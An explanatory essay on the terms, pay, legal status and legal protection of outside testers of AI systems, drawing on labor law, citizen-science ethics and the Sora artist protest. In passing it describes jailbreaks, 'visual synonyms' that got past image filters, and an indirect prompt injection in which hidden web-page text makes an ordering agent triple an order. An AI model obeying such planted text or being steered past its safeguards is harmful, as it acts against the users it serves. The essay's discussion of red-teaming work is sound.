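# Fair terms for outside contributors to AI safety testing

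## Who tests AI systems from outside, and what is exchanged

AI red teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave so that its developer can fix the failure. The US military coined the term for war games in which some of its own forces played the enemy. "Red" referred to the Soviet Union, the enemy during the Cold War. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces how the practice spread to computer security, where red teams stage break-ins, and then to AI. Chatbot testers mostly type requests, read the replies and try again, often looking for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. When testing an AI agent, a system that browses the web or acts on a user's behalf, they may instead plant a trap where the agent will come across it.

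AI developers test their systems with their own staff and with people they do not employ. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) lists contracted experts, volunteers, crowdworkers and ordinary users alongside permanent employees. An outside contributor is anyone who tests an AI system, or writes test material for one, without being employed by its developer. The host is the AI company, government institute, nonprofit or specialist firm that runs the program and sets its terms. Sometimes a separate sponsor funds the program and may receive the data.

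### Why developers look outside

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why the company uses outside testers: they discover new risks, get past existing defenses, know things the staff does not, and have less of a stake in the results. For example, people testing the speech feature of GPT-4o found that the model would sometimes unexpectedly imitate the user's own voice. Testers of the image generator DALL-E got past its filters for sexual content with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI also needed scientists to judge how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biology experiments.

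Another argument for outside testing is that it can draw on many more people. In August 2025 OpenAI offered a $500,000 prize pool for new flaws in two models that it had released for anyone to download. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, quotes the company's reasoning that deeply hidden flaws call for "thousands of independent minds attacking from novel angles". Kahn (2026), for example, reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the top performer on Gray Swan's original Arena, an online contest platform, was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking models.

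Crowds also miss things. For an early Anthropic study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers and saw none that targeted the models' ability to write code. The company's own staff, testing informally, found a class of attack missing from the crowd's data, in which the user asks the model to play a malevolent character. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the number of independent minds was much smaller than the headcount. What a crowd finds seems to depend at least as much on who is in it and what the instructions suggest as on its size.

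Credibility is harder to assess. Ahmad and colleagues say that independent experts strengthen trust in the results by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. That must be right up to a point, since a company that grades its own product invites suspicion. But if the company decides which version outsiders may test, which findings count and what the public can read, the outsiders are independent mainly in that they are not on its payroll. Gillespie and colleagues note that companies advertise red teaming when they launch products, and that some critics call it "security theater". Weedon asks developers to disclose whether findings led to changes or only to documentation, which readers of a launch announcement otherwise have little way of knowing.

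Demand for outside testers has not fallen as AI has taken over more of the testing. In September 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI using a rival company's model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. In early November, OpenAI announced a joint exercise with the security firm Cathedral, whose researchers will use OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's defenses. OpenAI also raised its bounties that week.

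### Five ways to take part

At an open public event, a host lets anyone who attends test AI models. The best-known one, at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, drew more than 2,000 volunteers; the AI Democracy Projects brought in local election officials. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues observed three such events and summarize the usual format in four steps: gather critical thinkers, give them access, ask them to bring out bad behavior, and analyze what they found in order to fix the model and test its successors. The events also educate the public, but their format limits the public to evaluating finished systems, with no say over those still in development.

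A bounty pays for qualifying reports of failures and usually pays nothing for other reports. A standing bounty has no closing date. OpenAI has a standing bounty for security flaws, which rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. That month OpenAI (2026) opened a second one for safety. It accepts, for instance, reports of text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak private information. It excludes ordinary jailbreaks, but the company runs private campaigns for certain kinds of harm, such as biological risks, and researchers can apply to join them. Other bounties are by invitation, such as one in which Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many requests, against safeguards it had not yet released.

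Contests have an end date and a fixed prize fund. In October 2026 Gray Swan opened one with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and added scenarios each week until November 2. Contestants used indirect prompt injection, which Kahn describes as hiding instructions in a web page or forum post that an agent will read during a task. The UK AI Security Institute has backed a contest on the same platform.

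Some outside specialists write questions for benchmarks, the sets of test questions on which developers score their models. They write questions from their own fields, each with an answer that a grader can check. The host tries the questions on current models and keeps the ones that the models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions came largely from outside academics, is a well-known example. Contributors don't have to provoke a model into producing harmful output, but they do need enough expertise to write questions it can't answer correctly, which gets harder every year.

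Crowdwork consists of small paid tasks that an online platform distributes to people it does not employ. The Anthropic study is the historical example in AI safety. Between November 2021 and June 2022, the company recruited 307 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, all in the United States, and told them to "make the AI behave badly". Each task was a set of five conversations. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, then rated the attack's success from 0 to 4 at the end of the conversation. Much of the value came from the choices between replies, which Ganguli and colleagues used to train a second model that scores replies for harm. They then used the scores to make the assistant safer.

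A person can move between these forms. Gray Swan invites top performers from its public contests to work on private testing jobs, and now offers training certificates to beginners, who can show them to others.

### One contribution from sign-up to reuse

Suppose a pharmacist named Ruth enters a contest targeting an AI agent that orders medicines for a clinic. The terms of this hypothetical contest come from real programs.

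An outside tester begins by accepting the rules, which settle several terms of the exchange before she sees the model. The rules give her a status, such as contestant, contractor, research participant or volunteer. They may also require her to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep stated information secret. On Gray Swan's public Arena, everyone attacks models with their guardrails on, but the company also runs private arenas, sometimes with the guardrails off, for vetted people who have signed an NDA. The tester also gives her consent at this stage. Anthropic, for example, warned its crowdworkers about the kind of content they might see and told them that it might publish their transcripts without names.

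Then Ruth starts testing. The host has chosen what she can access and what she may do. Ahmad and colleagues describe access ranging from raw early snapshots, which are useful for learning what a model can do at its worst, to the finished product with all its defenses. A good program includes a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow the stated rules. Ruth needs it because her attempts look much like a criminal's from the server's side. If she has to read disturbing material, the duty of care starts now too, and the freedom to stop or choose another topic probably helps most at this stage.

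After two evenings, Ruth finds that a line of white text on a supplier's web page makes the agent triple an order. She has to write this up to submit it. OpenAI asks its red teamers for some combination of the prompt and the reply, the category of harm, a severity rating and the reasoning behind it. Its safety bounty accepts this kind of hijacking only if it works at least half the time, so under that rule Ruth would spend a third evening repeating the attack. Once she submits her report, the host has her data, whatever it later decides about her reward.

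Judging comes next and starts with triage, which sorts submissions into those that get a full review and those that do not. Much depends on the criteria. In a bounty test of a new defense, for example, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. A real finding may also fit no existing rule. Ahmad and colleagues say that OpenAI's teams then have to decide whether to write a new policy or change the behavior they want from the model. For Ruth, the terms at this stage are who judges, by what standard, and whether she can object.

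Outside testers may then receive payment and credit, which can be a place on a leaderboard, a certificate, a line of thanks or a share in authorship. Payments vary widely. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a security program that now pays more for well-documented reports and gives larger bonuses to people in the higher tiers of a loyalty scheme. Volunteers at public events may receive only the experience.

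The host can keep using what Ruth sent after it awards the prize. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used red teamers' prompts as seeds, had GPT-4 generate many similar ones, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused the bad prompts or rewrote them adequately. This gave the company an automated test it could rerun cheaply. Anthropic trained models on its crowdworkers' choices and then released the attacks for anyone to study. Ruth's line of white text could also be useful for years, and the terms she accepted on the first evening determine whether she has any say in how it is used.

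### What each side gives

Contributors give time, some of it without result. Anthropic estimates that the 183 active participants in the test of its new defense spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Contributors also give skill, which is harder to acquire than it used to be. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that setting up attacks on agents takes far more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do the work. Contributors also give data, silence and obedience to rules. The last two are easy to overlook because nobody bills for them. Some of the silence has a good reason, since a jailbreak disclosed before it is fixed can help people with bad intentions. Silence is also convenient for hosts. Ganguli and colleagues remark that most organizations that do red teaming have strong incentives against sharing what they find.

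In return, hosts give contributors access to their models, which can be valuable by itself. Ahmad and colleagues worry that people who see a model early may gain an unfair advantage in research or business. Hosts also offer money and credit, sometimes one in place of the other. Gillespie and colleagues observe that companies have compensated experts in "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights rather than dollars". Legal protection covers less than contributors may assume, because a host can make promises only on its own behalf. OpenAI's safety bounty covers some attacks that pass through other companies' tools, but OpenAI tells testers to comply with those companies' terms as well. Hosts can also provide care, such as warnings, breaks and access to counseling, though how much volunteers and crowdworkers get depends on what the organizer is willing to provide.

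Contributors also give their hours and data first, while money and credit usually depend on a decision that the host or its judges make afterwards. Crowdwork at a fixed rate is the main exception. Hosts have their own costs, which can be much larger than what they pay contributors. Anthropic put the cost of its crowdworkers at $60,000 or more, and estimated that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold.

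### The two closest precedents

Citizen science is research in which members of the public, usually unpaid, collect or analyze data. In the project Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sorted telescope images of galaxies by shape. Citizen science resembles AI testing because an institution needs more people than it can hire and has to decide what it owes to contributors who are neither staff nor customers. But citizen science mostly serves public knowledge, and volunteers can generally see what came of their work, whereas a finding about an AI system may improve a company's product and stay under an NDA. Crowdwork is also relevant because it supplied some of the first AI red teamers, and its platforms already have established practices for task rates, rejected work and upsetting content. Crowdworkers are paid for tasks but seldom credited. Anthropic's public dataset identifies each worker by an arbitrary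 number, which protects people who wrote hateful things on request but also prevents them from using the dataset to prove they contributed.

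## Worker, contestant, research participant or co-author

Ruth's three evenings with the clinic's agent, and the line of white text she wrote to attack it, could fall under four different sets of rules. If the host had employed her, it would owe her wages for all three evenings, including the hours that produced nothing. As a contestant, she gets a prize only if the judges accept her attack. If a university had recruited her for a study of how pharmacists test AI agents, an ethics board would have reviewed the plan first, and she could have quit at any point without penalty. If the host had offered authorship to people whose attacks it published, her name would be on the paper and she could object to a draft that misdescribed her attack.

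The host usually sets the contributor's role in terms it writes before anyone signs up. Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *Digital Labor*, reviewed 143 papers on online gig work and observed that workers' rights and recognition often depend on how they are classified. Labor law is the main outside check on the host's choice, because courts in many countries give more weight to how people actually work than to what the contract calls them.

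### What each role brings

Employees have the strongest claim to pay. Wage and hours laws typically set a minimum rate for time worked and a higher one for overtime, whether or not the employer can use the work. A self-employed contractor's claim depends mostly on the contract. A sought-after specialist may earn far more than the minimum wage, but the lack of a guaranteed minimum matters a lot to someone doing small online tasks. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a European Commission estimate that companies wrongly classify one in five platform workers as independent contractors, which denies those workers the minimum wage and other protections.

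Contestants rely on the published rules, which set out who may enter, what counts as success, how large the prizes are and when the contest closes. A host that refused a prize to a valid winner would break its own terms, but it owes the losers nothing. Research on other online contests suggests that few people earn their living from them. Eurofound (2018), the EU's research agency for living and working conditions, interviewed people doing several kinds of platform work, and none of the online contestants earned their main income from contests. Eurofound still treats contests as a type of platform work in which people do part or all of a task before they know whether they will earn anything.

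Research participants have protection because somebody is studying them. US federal rules define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher collects information, and they apply mainly to research that federal agencies run or fund. A tester's status therefore depends partly on what the host records. She is closer to a lab assistant than to a subject if the host records only how the model behaved, but if it also asks about her training and mood and publishes the patterns, it is studying her too. In either case, a private company funding its own research may not have to seek an ethics review. Ethics boards look at risk, consent and privacy but don't set wages, though some worry that high payments could tempt people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

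Co-authors get their names on the work and normally a chance to read and correct the text before publication. Few people who do paid online tasks get anything similar. In *'Ghostcrafting AI'* (Rahman and Sultana, 2025), 34 Bangladeshi platform workers and others in the industry described how clients and platforms made workers sign NDAs, barred them from showing finished work in their portfolios and sometimes threatened legal action if they claimed authorship. An ethics board approved the interviews, which lasted 45 to 60 minutes, and participants gave informed consent and received pseudonyms. The workers therefore had formal safeguards as research participants but few in the jobs they described.

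A person can hold several roles at once. A contest can offer authorship as well as prizes, and a paid crowdworker can also be the subject of a study. A host can combine the protections for each role if it accepts the added cost and trouble.

### Whether the EU's platform law reaches AI testing

The most important new law here is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. Its best-known provision is a presumption of employment. When the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, a court must treat that person as an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The presumption doesn't apply in tax, criminal or social security cases unless a country chooses to extend it to them. For contracts already running on December 2, 2026, it applies only from that date.

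That was also the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. All but four missed it (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The four that met it were Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli reported that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. The delay matters to individuals because a directive binds governments, and people generally can't enforce it against a private company until it is written into national law. A tester in Vilnius may be able to use the presumption now, while a tester in Berlin has to rely on older German law.

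The directive counts a business as a platform if it provides a service at least partly online and at a customer's request, organizes individuals' paid work as an essential part of that service, and uses automated systems to monitor people or help make decisions about them. Among the kinds of AI testing, crowdwork fits this definition best, and the directive's preamble mentions microwork and crowdwork platforms by name. A platform that hands out red-teaming tasks at fixed rates, and uses software to screen or rate the people doing them, would probably qualify for any work done inside the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. Anthropic's early crowdworkers were all in the United States, so the directive would not have covered them.

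Public events that rely on volunteers are also not covered, because the preamble excludes organizers of volunteer activities. It is unclear whether an AI company that runs a bounty on its own product is covered. The preamble allows for a platform that is its own customer, but an AI company mainly sells access to a model, and its bounty looks incidental to that business. A specialist firm that runs bounties or contests for many clients is more likely to be covered, because its business is getting outsiders to attack models.

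Contests are also hard to classify because the directive covers work that people do "in return for payment". A winner clearly received money for an attack, but a loser did the same kind of work for a chance at money, and it is unclear from the definition whether a chance is enough. If it isn't, whether someone was doing platform work could depend on how the judges ruled weeks later, which would be odd for a law about working conditions. If it is, many photography and coding competitions might also be covered. A platform must also play a significant role in matching clients' demand with people available for a specific task, and a contest open to anyone involves little matching.

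Even on a platform that qualified, contestants would have trouble using the presumption, because it requires facts that indicate direction and control, and they choose their own hours and methods. Eurofound contrasts them on this point with people such as delivery riders, who have little control over their working time and whose platforms monitor their performance. In January 2024, an article in Social Europe warned that even people whose work a platform organizes might struggle to qualify under an earlier draft of the law, because the EU's top court ties worker status to subordination. The private testing jobs that contest firms offer their best performers seem more likely to qualify, at least where the firm sets the hours, assigns the model and tracks each person's output.

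Contestants might benefit more from the directive's rules on automated decisions, many of which cover everyone who does platform work, employed or not. Only a human may decide to suspend an account. If an automated system made or supported a decision to refuse payment for someone's work, the platform must give written reasons. This duty could apply if an AI judge rejected Ruth's attack, provided that her contest counts as platform work, but it would not entitle her to a wage.

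### The global treaty of June 2026

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labor standards. On June 12, 2026, its annual conference adopted Convention 193, the first binding global treaty on platform work, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the United States voted against it and the United Kingdom abstained. The American vote matters for AI testing because the treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and many of the largest hosts and sponsors are American companies.

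The ILO's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) defines a platform worker broadly, as anyone "employed or engaged to work" through a platform for payment, online or in person, whatever their employment status. The ITF, a federation of transport unions, celebrated "rights that don't depend on a label" in *Historic victory for platform workers*. Some of the rights, including the right to organize and the right to a safe and healthy working environment, do apply regardless of employment status, but pay protections partly depend on it. Governments must ensure that employees on platforms receive at least the minimum wage where there is one, but they need only consider doing the same for self-employed people. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre points out that the treaty doesn't end the debate over employment status and leaves much of it to national interpretation.

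The most detailed early reading is *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* by De Stefano (2026), a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations and drafted a model treaty at the unions' request. De Stefano argues that the definition excludes mere noticeboards, meaning sites that let people post advertisements but do not structure the work, the ranking or the payment. A contest platform sets the targets, judges the entries, ranks the entrants and pays the winners, so it would be hard to present as a noticeboard.

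Losing contestants have the same problem under the treaty as under the EU directive, but the treaty's wording is worse for them. It defines payment as the amount due under law, a collective agreement or a contract in exchange for work, and under ordinary contest rules no amount is due to someone who loses. A government that wanted to protect contestants could argue that they did the work to earn money, which is how most people would describe it. Governments could also leave contestants out by using another clause, which lets countries exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where special and substantial problems arise, after consulting both sides. The conference had also planned a recommendation with more detailed guidance, but the negotiators ran out of time.

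### Standards from citizen science and crowdwork

Both older fields have set standards for people whom employment law mostly leaves out. In 2015 the European Citizen Science Association published its *Ten Principles of Citizen Science*, under which volunteers should have a meaningful role and projects should produce real science. Scientists and volunteers should both benefit. Volunteers may take part in several stages of the research if they wish, and they should get feedback and be acknowledged in the published results. Projects should make their data public, and where possible their results free to read, unless security or privacy prevents it. Under the remaining principles, projects should treat citizen science as a method with biases to control for, evaluate the participants' experience along with the data, and attend to legal and ethical matters such as copyright and confidentiality.

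None of the ten requires payment. A public red-teaming event could meet several of them at little expense, for instance by telling people what became of their findings. Others fit commercial AI testing badly. Public events offer only finished systems, so volunteers cannot join earlier stages. Open data conflicts with keeping a jailbreak secret, although the exception for security allows secrecy at least until the company has fixed the problem.

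*A framework for addressing ethical issues in citizen science*, published the same year by David Resnik, Kevin Elliott and Aubrey Miller, concentrates on data quality and integrity, data sharing and intellectual property, conflicts of interest, and exploitation. Conflicts of interest are different in AI testing. A resident who measures pollution from a nearby factory may have a stake in a high reading, but in a test of a company's model the host usually cares most about the result. The framework includes exploitation even though volunteers in citizen science are usually willing. They are also usually unpaid, so lack of pay alone can't make a project exploitative, or nearly all citizen science would be.

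The best-known yardstick for platform work is Fairwork, a research project based at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center. It scores platforms out of ten on five principles: fair pay, fair conditions, fair contracts, fair management and fair representation. Each principle carries one point for a basic standard and another for a more demanding one. In online work, the basic standard for pay is that workers are paid on time for all the work they complete. A contest fails this standard by design because it pays only the winners. Fair management includes a proper way to challenge decisions, and fair representation means that workers can organize and have a collective voice. Contestants who live in different countries and compete for the same prizes would find it hard to organize in this way.

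The two sets of standards differ about money because the citizen science principles suit volunteers who want knowledge to become public, while Fairwork's suit workers who need the income. A lawyer who tricks chatbots for fun, on a platform that AI companies sponsor, doesn't quite fit either group, so judging whether that lawyer is getting a fair deal requires an argument about fairness itself.

### When a willing contribution can be unfair

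The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that an exchange can be unfair even when both sides agree to it and both gain. Suppose a motorist slides off a remote road in a snowstorm, and the only tow-truck driver for miles demands twenty times the usual price. The motorist pays and is glad not to spend the night in the car. Most people would still think the tow-truck driver took unfair advantage.

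The argument applies to AI testing roughly as follows. Outside contributors find failures that the company would otherwise have missed or paid its staff to find. Fixing these failures makes the product more valuable, and the company keeps most of the added value because it wrote the terms and no single contributor could negotiate them. The contributor's consent and enjoyment show that she preferred this deal to no deal, as the motorist did, but they can't settle whether the division was fair.

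The comparison is weakest on its most important point, because the motorist had no other way home, whereas a hobbyist can stop at any time. Wertheimer considered a price fair if it was roughly what a competitive market would produce. If thousands of people are willing to attack a chatbot without pay, that price may be close to zero, so a critic needs another reason to call the terms unfair.

One possible reason is financial need. Many of the Bangladeshi workers whom Rahman and Sultana met relied on platform work for their livelihood, and they could lose their ratings and future jobs if they turned down bad terms. Exploitation seems too strong a word for a weekend contest, but it fits a crowdworker in that position fairly well. Even people with other income can lose out, since Eurofound found that those who do platform work on the side report a disproportionate number of unpaid hours.

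Critics can also point to the prices that companies set. If a volunteer at a public event gave Anthropic a universal jailbreak as good as those its invitation-only bounty paid for, the company could hardly claim that the finding had no value. It could answer that it had promised the volunteer nothing, or that the bounty pays for weeks of skilled work against one stated target, while most volunteers find little. These are decent reasons for the difference in price, but the company would have to give them.

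The best reply to the critics is that they overlook why people take part. Some contributors want to learn a skill that is in demand. Some enjoy the puzzle as others enjoy chess, and chess clubs are not expected to pay their members. Others want to make AI safer for everyone, in which case the company's profit is only part of the good their work does. A contributor who spends an absorbing evening and learns something may already have had a fair return. Companies also have no duty to hold public events, and if critics make unpaid ones look shameful, companies may test in private instead. The people the critics meant to protect would then lose something they valued.

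The practical worry is real, but it doesn't justify every set of terms. Someone who opens a restaurant takes on duties to the cooks and guests, even though they had no duty to open it.

Much of the disagreement is about checkable facts. A critic should be able to name a better term that contributors wanted and the host could afford, such as a small payment for serious entries that fall short. The critic also needs evidence that the host left it out because contributors couldn't insist on it. Citing the company's valuation isn't enough, since most of that value comes from elsewhere. A defender of unpaid testing has to show that contributors really do learn and have fun, including those who lost or dropped out, who are harder to find than satisfied winners. A claim of public benefit also needs evidence that the company fixed the problem or let others learn from it, since the public doesn't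 benefit from a finding that stays under an NDA and changes nothing.

Both sides should also agree on what "informed" means. Contributors need the facts that might change their minds, such as who is paying for the program and whether it doubles as advertising.

### The Sora protest

OpenAI gave about 300 artists access to its video generator Sora before releasing it to the public. On November 26, 2024, a group of them let anyone use the tool through a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They added an open letter addressed to "corporate AI overlords". Goldman (2024) explains in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that the group had shared access to Sora, not the model itself. OpenAI shut off that access the same day.

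The artists wrote that OpenAI had promised to make them "early testers, red teamers, and creative partners", but that they had instead become "unpaid R&D" and were helping to persuade the world that Sora was good for artists. Artnet reports that they also objected to an internal competition that let a few of them screen their films for what they considered minimal compensation, and to a rule that OpenAI had to approve every video before anyone could share it. By this account, they tested the product without a wage, competed for a few rewards, and lacked a partner's say over what the public saw, despite being called creative partners.

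OpenAI said that participation was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool". A spokesperson added that the company had been glad to offer free access and would keep supporting artists through grants and events.

This is a fairly strong reply to the charge of unpaid labor. If nobody had to test anything, an artist could have spent months making videos with a tool other people were waiting for and given OpenAI nothing in return. A court looking for direction and control would find little apart from the approval rule, which governed publicity more than work.

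The reply is much weaker on how the two sides divided the gains. The same spokesperson said that hundreds of artists had shaped Sora's development and helped set priorities for features and safeguards, so by OpenAI's own account their contributions were useful. Being free to leave doesn't mean that free access was a fair return for them. The artists wrote that the compensation "pales in comparison" with the marketing value to OpenAI, but they didn't put a figure on either. It is also unclear how many of the 300 agreed with them. The rest may have been content, or they may have kept quiet because the program required confidentiality.

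Their best complaint is that they accepted an invitation to test and criticize a tool and found themselves in a publicity program. If that is true, it doesn't help much that they joined voluntarily, because they had agreed to something else. OpenAI could have answered this complaint by pointing to what it had told them in the invitation about publicity and approval, but its statement dealt only with whether they had to take part.

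The approval rule is harder to judge. An unreleased video generator can produce footage that misleads or harms people, which is a good reason to check clips before they circulate. But the same check would let OpenAI hold back clips that made Sora look bad, and outsiders couldn't tell why a clip was held back. Artnet asked the group whether OpenAI had the legal standing to stop them from sharing what they made and whether they feared repercussions, but they declined to answer.

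## Permission to test and freedom to publish

OpenAI ended the Sora protest by switching off the artists' access. A company can do the same to anyone who tests its models through an account, without a court's approval. It can also sue testers for breaking the terms of service they accepted when they opened the account, and two US anti-hacking laws may give it further grounds. A host that invites people to test usually promises not to use some of these powers. In return, contributors promise to follow its rules, which often include keeping quiet about what they find.

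### What testers risk without permission

Red teamers try to get an AI company's models to do things its usage policy prohibits. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the work behind published research on jailbreaks. Companies could close a researcher's account without giving a reason, and the team found an appeals process at only three of the seven developers it reviewed.

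The team knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One was the artist Reid Southen, a coauthor of the paper, who had found what he and a colleague called a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's image generator. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney's bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

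An academic who loses an account may also lose the means to do unrelated research. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers chose tamer problems for this reason, or waited to see what happened to others. They acknowledge that this evidence comes from informal conversations with people who did the research anyway, so it can't show how many gave up. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, so uncertainty may have deterred more people than bans did.

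The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It allows criminal charges and civil lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. How it applies to jailbreaks is unsettled. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to see information don't violate the act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. But the court left open whether breaking a limit that exists only in a contract can violate the act. AI companies have already accused people who probed their models of hacking. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to have claims dismissed by alleging that the newspaper had hacked its product to get evidence.

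In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. This policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for racist medical advice, which isn't a security flaw in the usual sense. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bounty platform HackerOne, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy helped security researchers but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

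Copyright law matters because AI systems are software. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. The Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, considers exemptions every three years. AI researchers petitioned for one, and the Justice Department wrote in favor of specific protections for them, but the Librarian refused the exemption in 2024.

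As the Center for Cybersecurity Policy explains, the Copyright Office refused the exemption but concluded that three common practices do not by themselves violate Section 1201: using prompts to get past a model's guardrails, opening new accounts after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast testers can send requests. The office therefore saw less need for an exemption. A company that threatened to sue under Section 1201 over an ordinary jailbreak would have a weak case.

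The ruling still leaves testers at legal risk. Opening a new account after a ban may breach the terms of service, and it could look worse under the CFAA than the original test did, because the company has made clear that the person is unwelcome. Someone who breaks encryption to study a model's biases may still violate Section 1201, since the existing exemption is for security research. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027. In 2024, the Justice Department was considering protections for people who report AI flaws, but HackerOne was still waiting for further guidance when it wrote its own framework in January 2026.

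### The safe-harbor proposal of 2024

Longpre and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that AI companies fill the gap with two voluntary promises. Under one, a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue anyone who did good-faith research and followed its disclosure rules. It would not bring DMCA claims, would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, and would waive any terms of service that prohibited it. If somebody else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the work was done in good faith. The promise would cover research into anything the company's usage policy forbids, including harmful or biased output.

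They considered it most important that a company not be the only judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic both reserved at the time. A promise not to sue people who act in good faith gives a critic little protection if the company can decide afterwards that the criticism was made in bad faith.

The technical safe harbor dealt with account bans. Companies would make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would not restrict research to protect their own interests. They would provide independent and timely review of access requests, hear appeals, and restore wrongly suspended accounts. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers on a company's behalf and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for sharing social media data.

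Researchers would have duties too. They would test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would avoid harming users or disrupting the service. If they came across other people's private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. The legal promise can withstand this objection because protection depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who sold a jailbreak to a fraudster would not qualify. The technical promise is harder to keep because a company's filters have to act during the conversation, when a biologist probing a safeguard may type much the same thing as someone who wants to make a weapon. Approving people in advance helps, but it favors those with an institution to vouch for them, which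 the Melbourne lawyer who did so well on Gray Swan's Arena might not have had.

A company's promise also can't make a crime legal. Producing certain images is a crime in some places, regardless of the purpose, so Longpre and colleagues asked governments for clear guidance and, where appropriate, safe harbors of their own.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the researchers who wrote the proposal found the scope somewhat ambiguous. According to their summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Cohere, another developer, permitted stress tests and adversarial attacks on its models but made no explicit legal promise. Three of them, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), then told policymakers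 in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) repeated the original finding almost a year later that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection.

### What companies promise in 2026

HackerOne runs bounties for other companies, including Anthropic. In January 2026, it introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of promises that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). These promises cover much of the legal half of the 2024 proposal.

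A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized. This is probably the most useful clause, because so much of the CFAA depends on authorization. The company also agrees not to take legal action over the research, and gives researchers a limited exemption from restrictive terms of service, which would otherwise forbid the work the company is inviting.

Another clause commits the company to support researchers if a third party pursues a claim over authorized work. Support could range from writing a letter to providing a lawyer, so a cautious tester would ask what the company has in mind. The last clause limits the safe harbor to systems that the company owns or controls. Ruth, the pharmacist who tested a clinic's ordering agent, would need to keep within that limit. The agent's developer could authorize her to attack the agent, but not to tamper with a real supplier's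 website to do so.

HackerOne also thinks a safe harbor should apply by default, since people do most of their testing before they submit a report or accept any terms. In its view, the company shouldn't withdraw protection retroactively or decide alone what counts as good faith. If the company and the tester disagree about good faith, they should look to common practice. A company that switches on the AI safe harbor has to ask HackerOne to switch it off.

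The framework has two significant gaps. Adopting it doesn't change what a program covers, so a company can display the badge on a program that leaves out some of its AI systems. None of the announced commitments expressly protects a tester's account from suspension, which the technical safe harbor was meant to do. The exemption from the terms of service may help, but a researcher who depends on an account would want that protection in writing.

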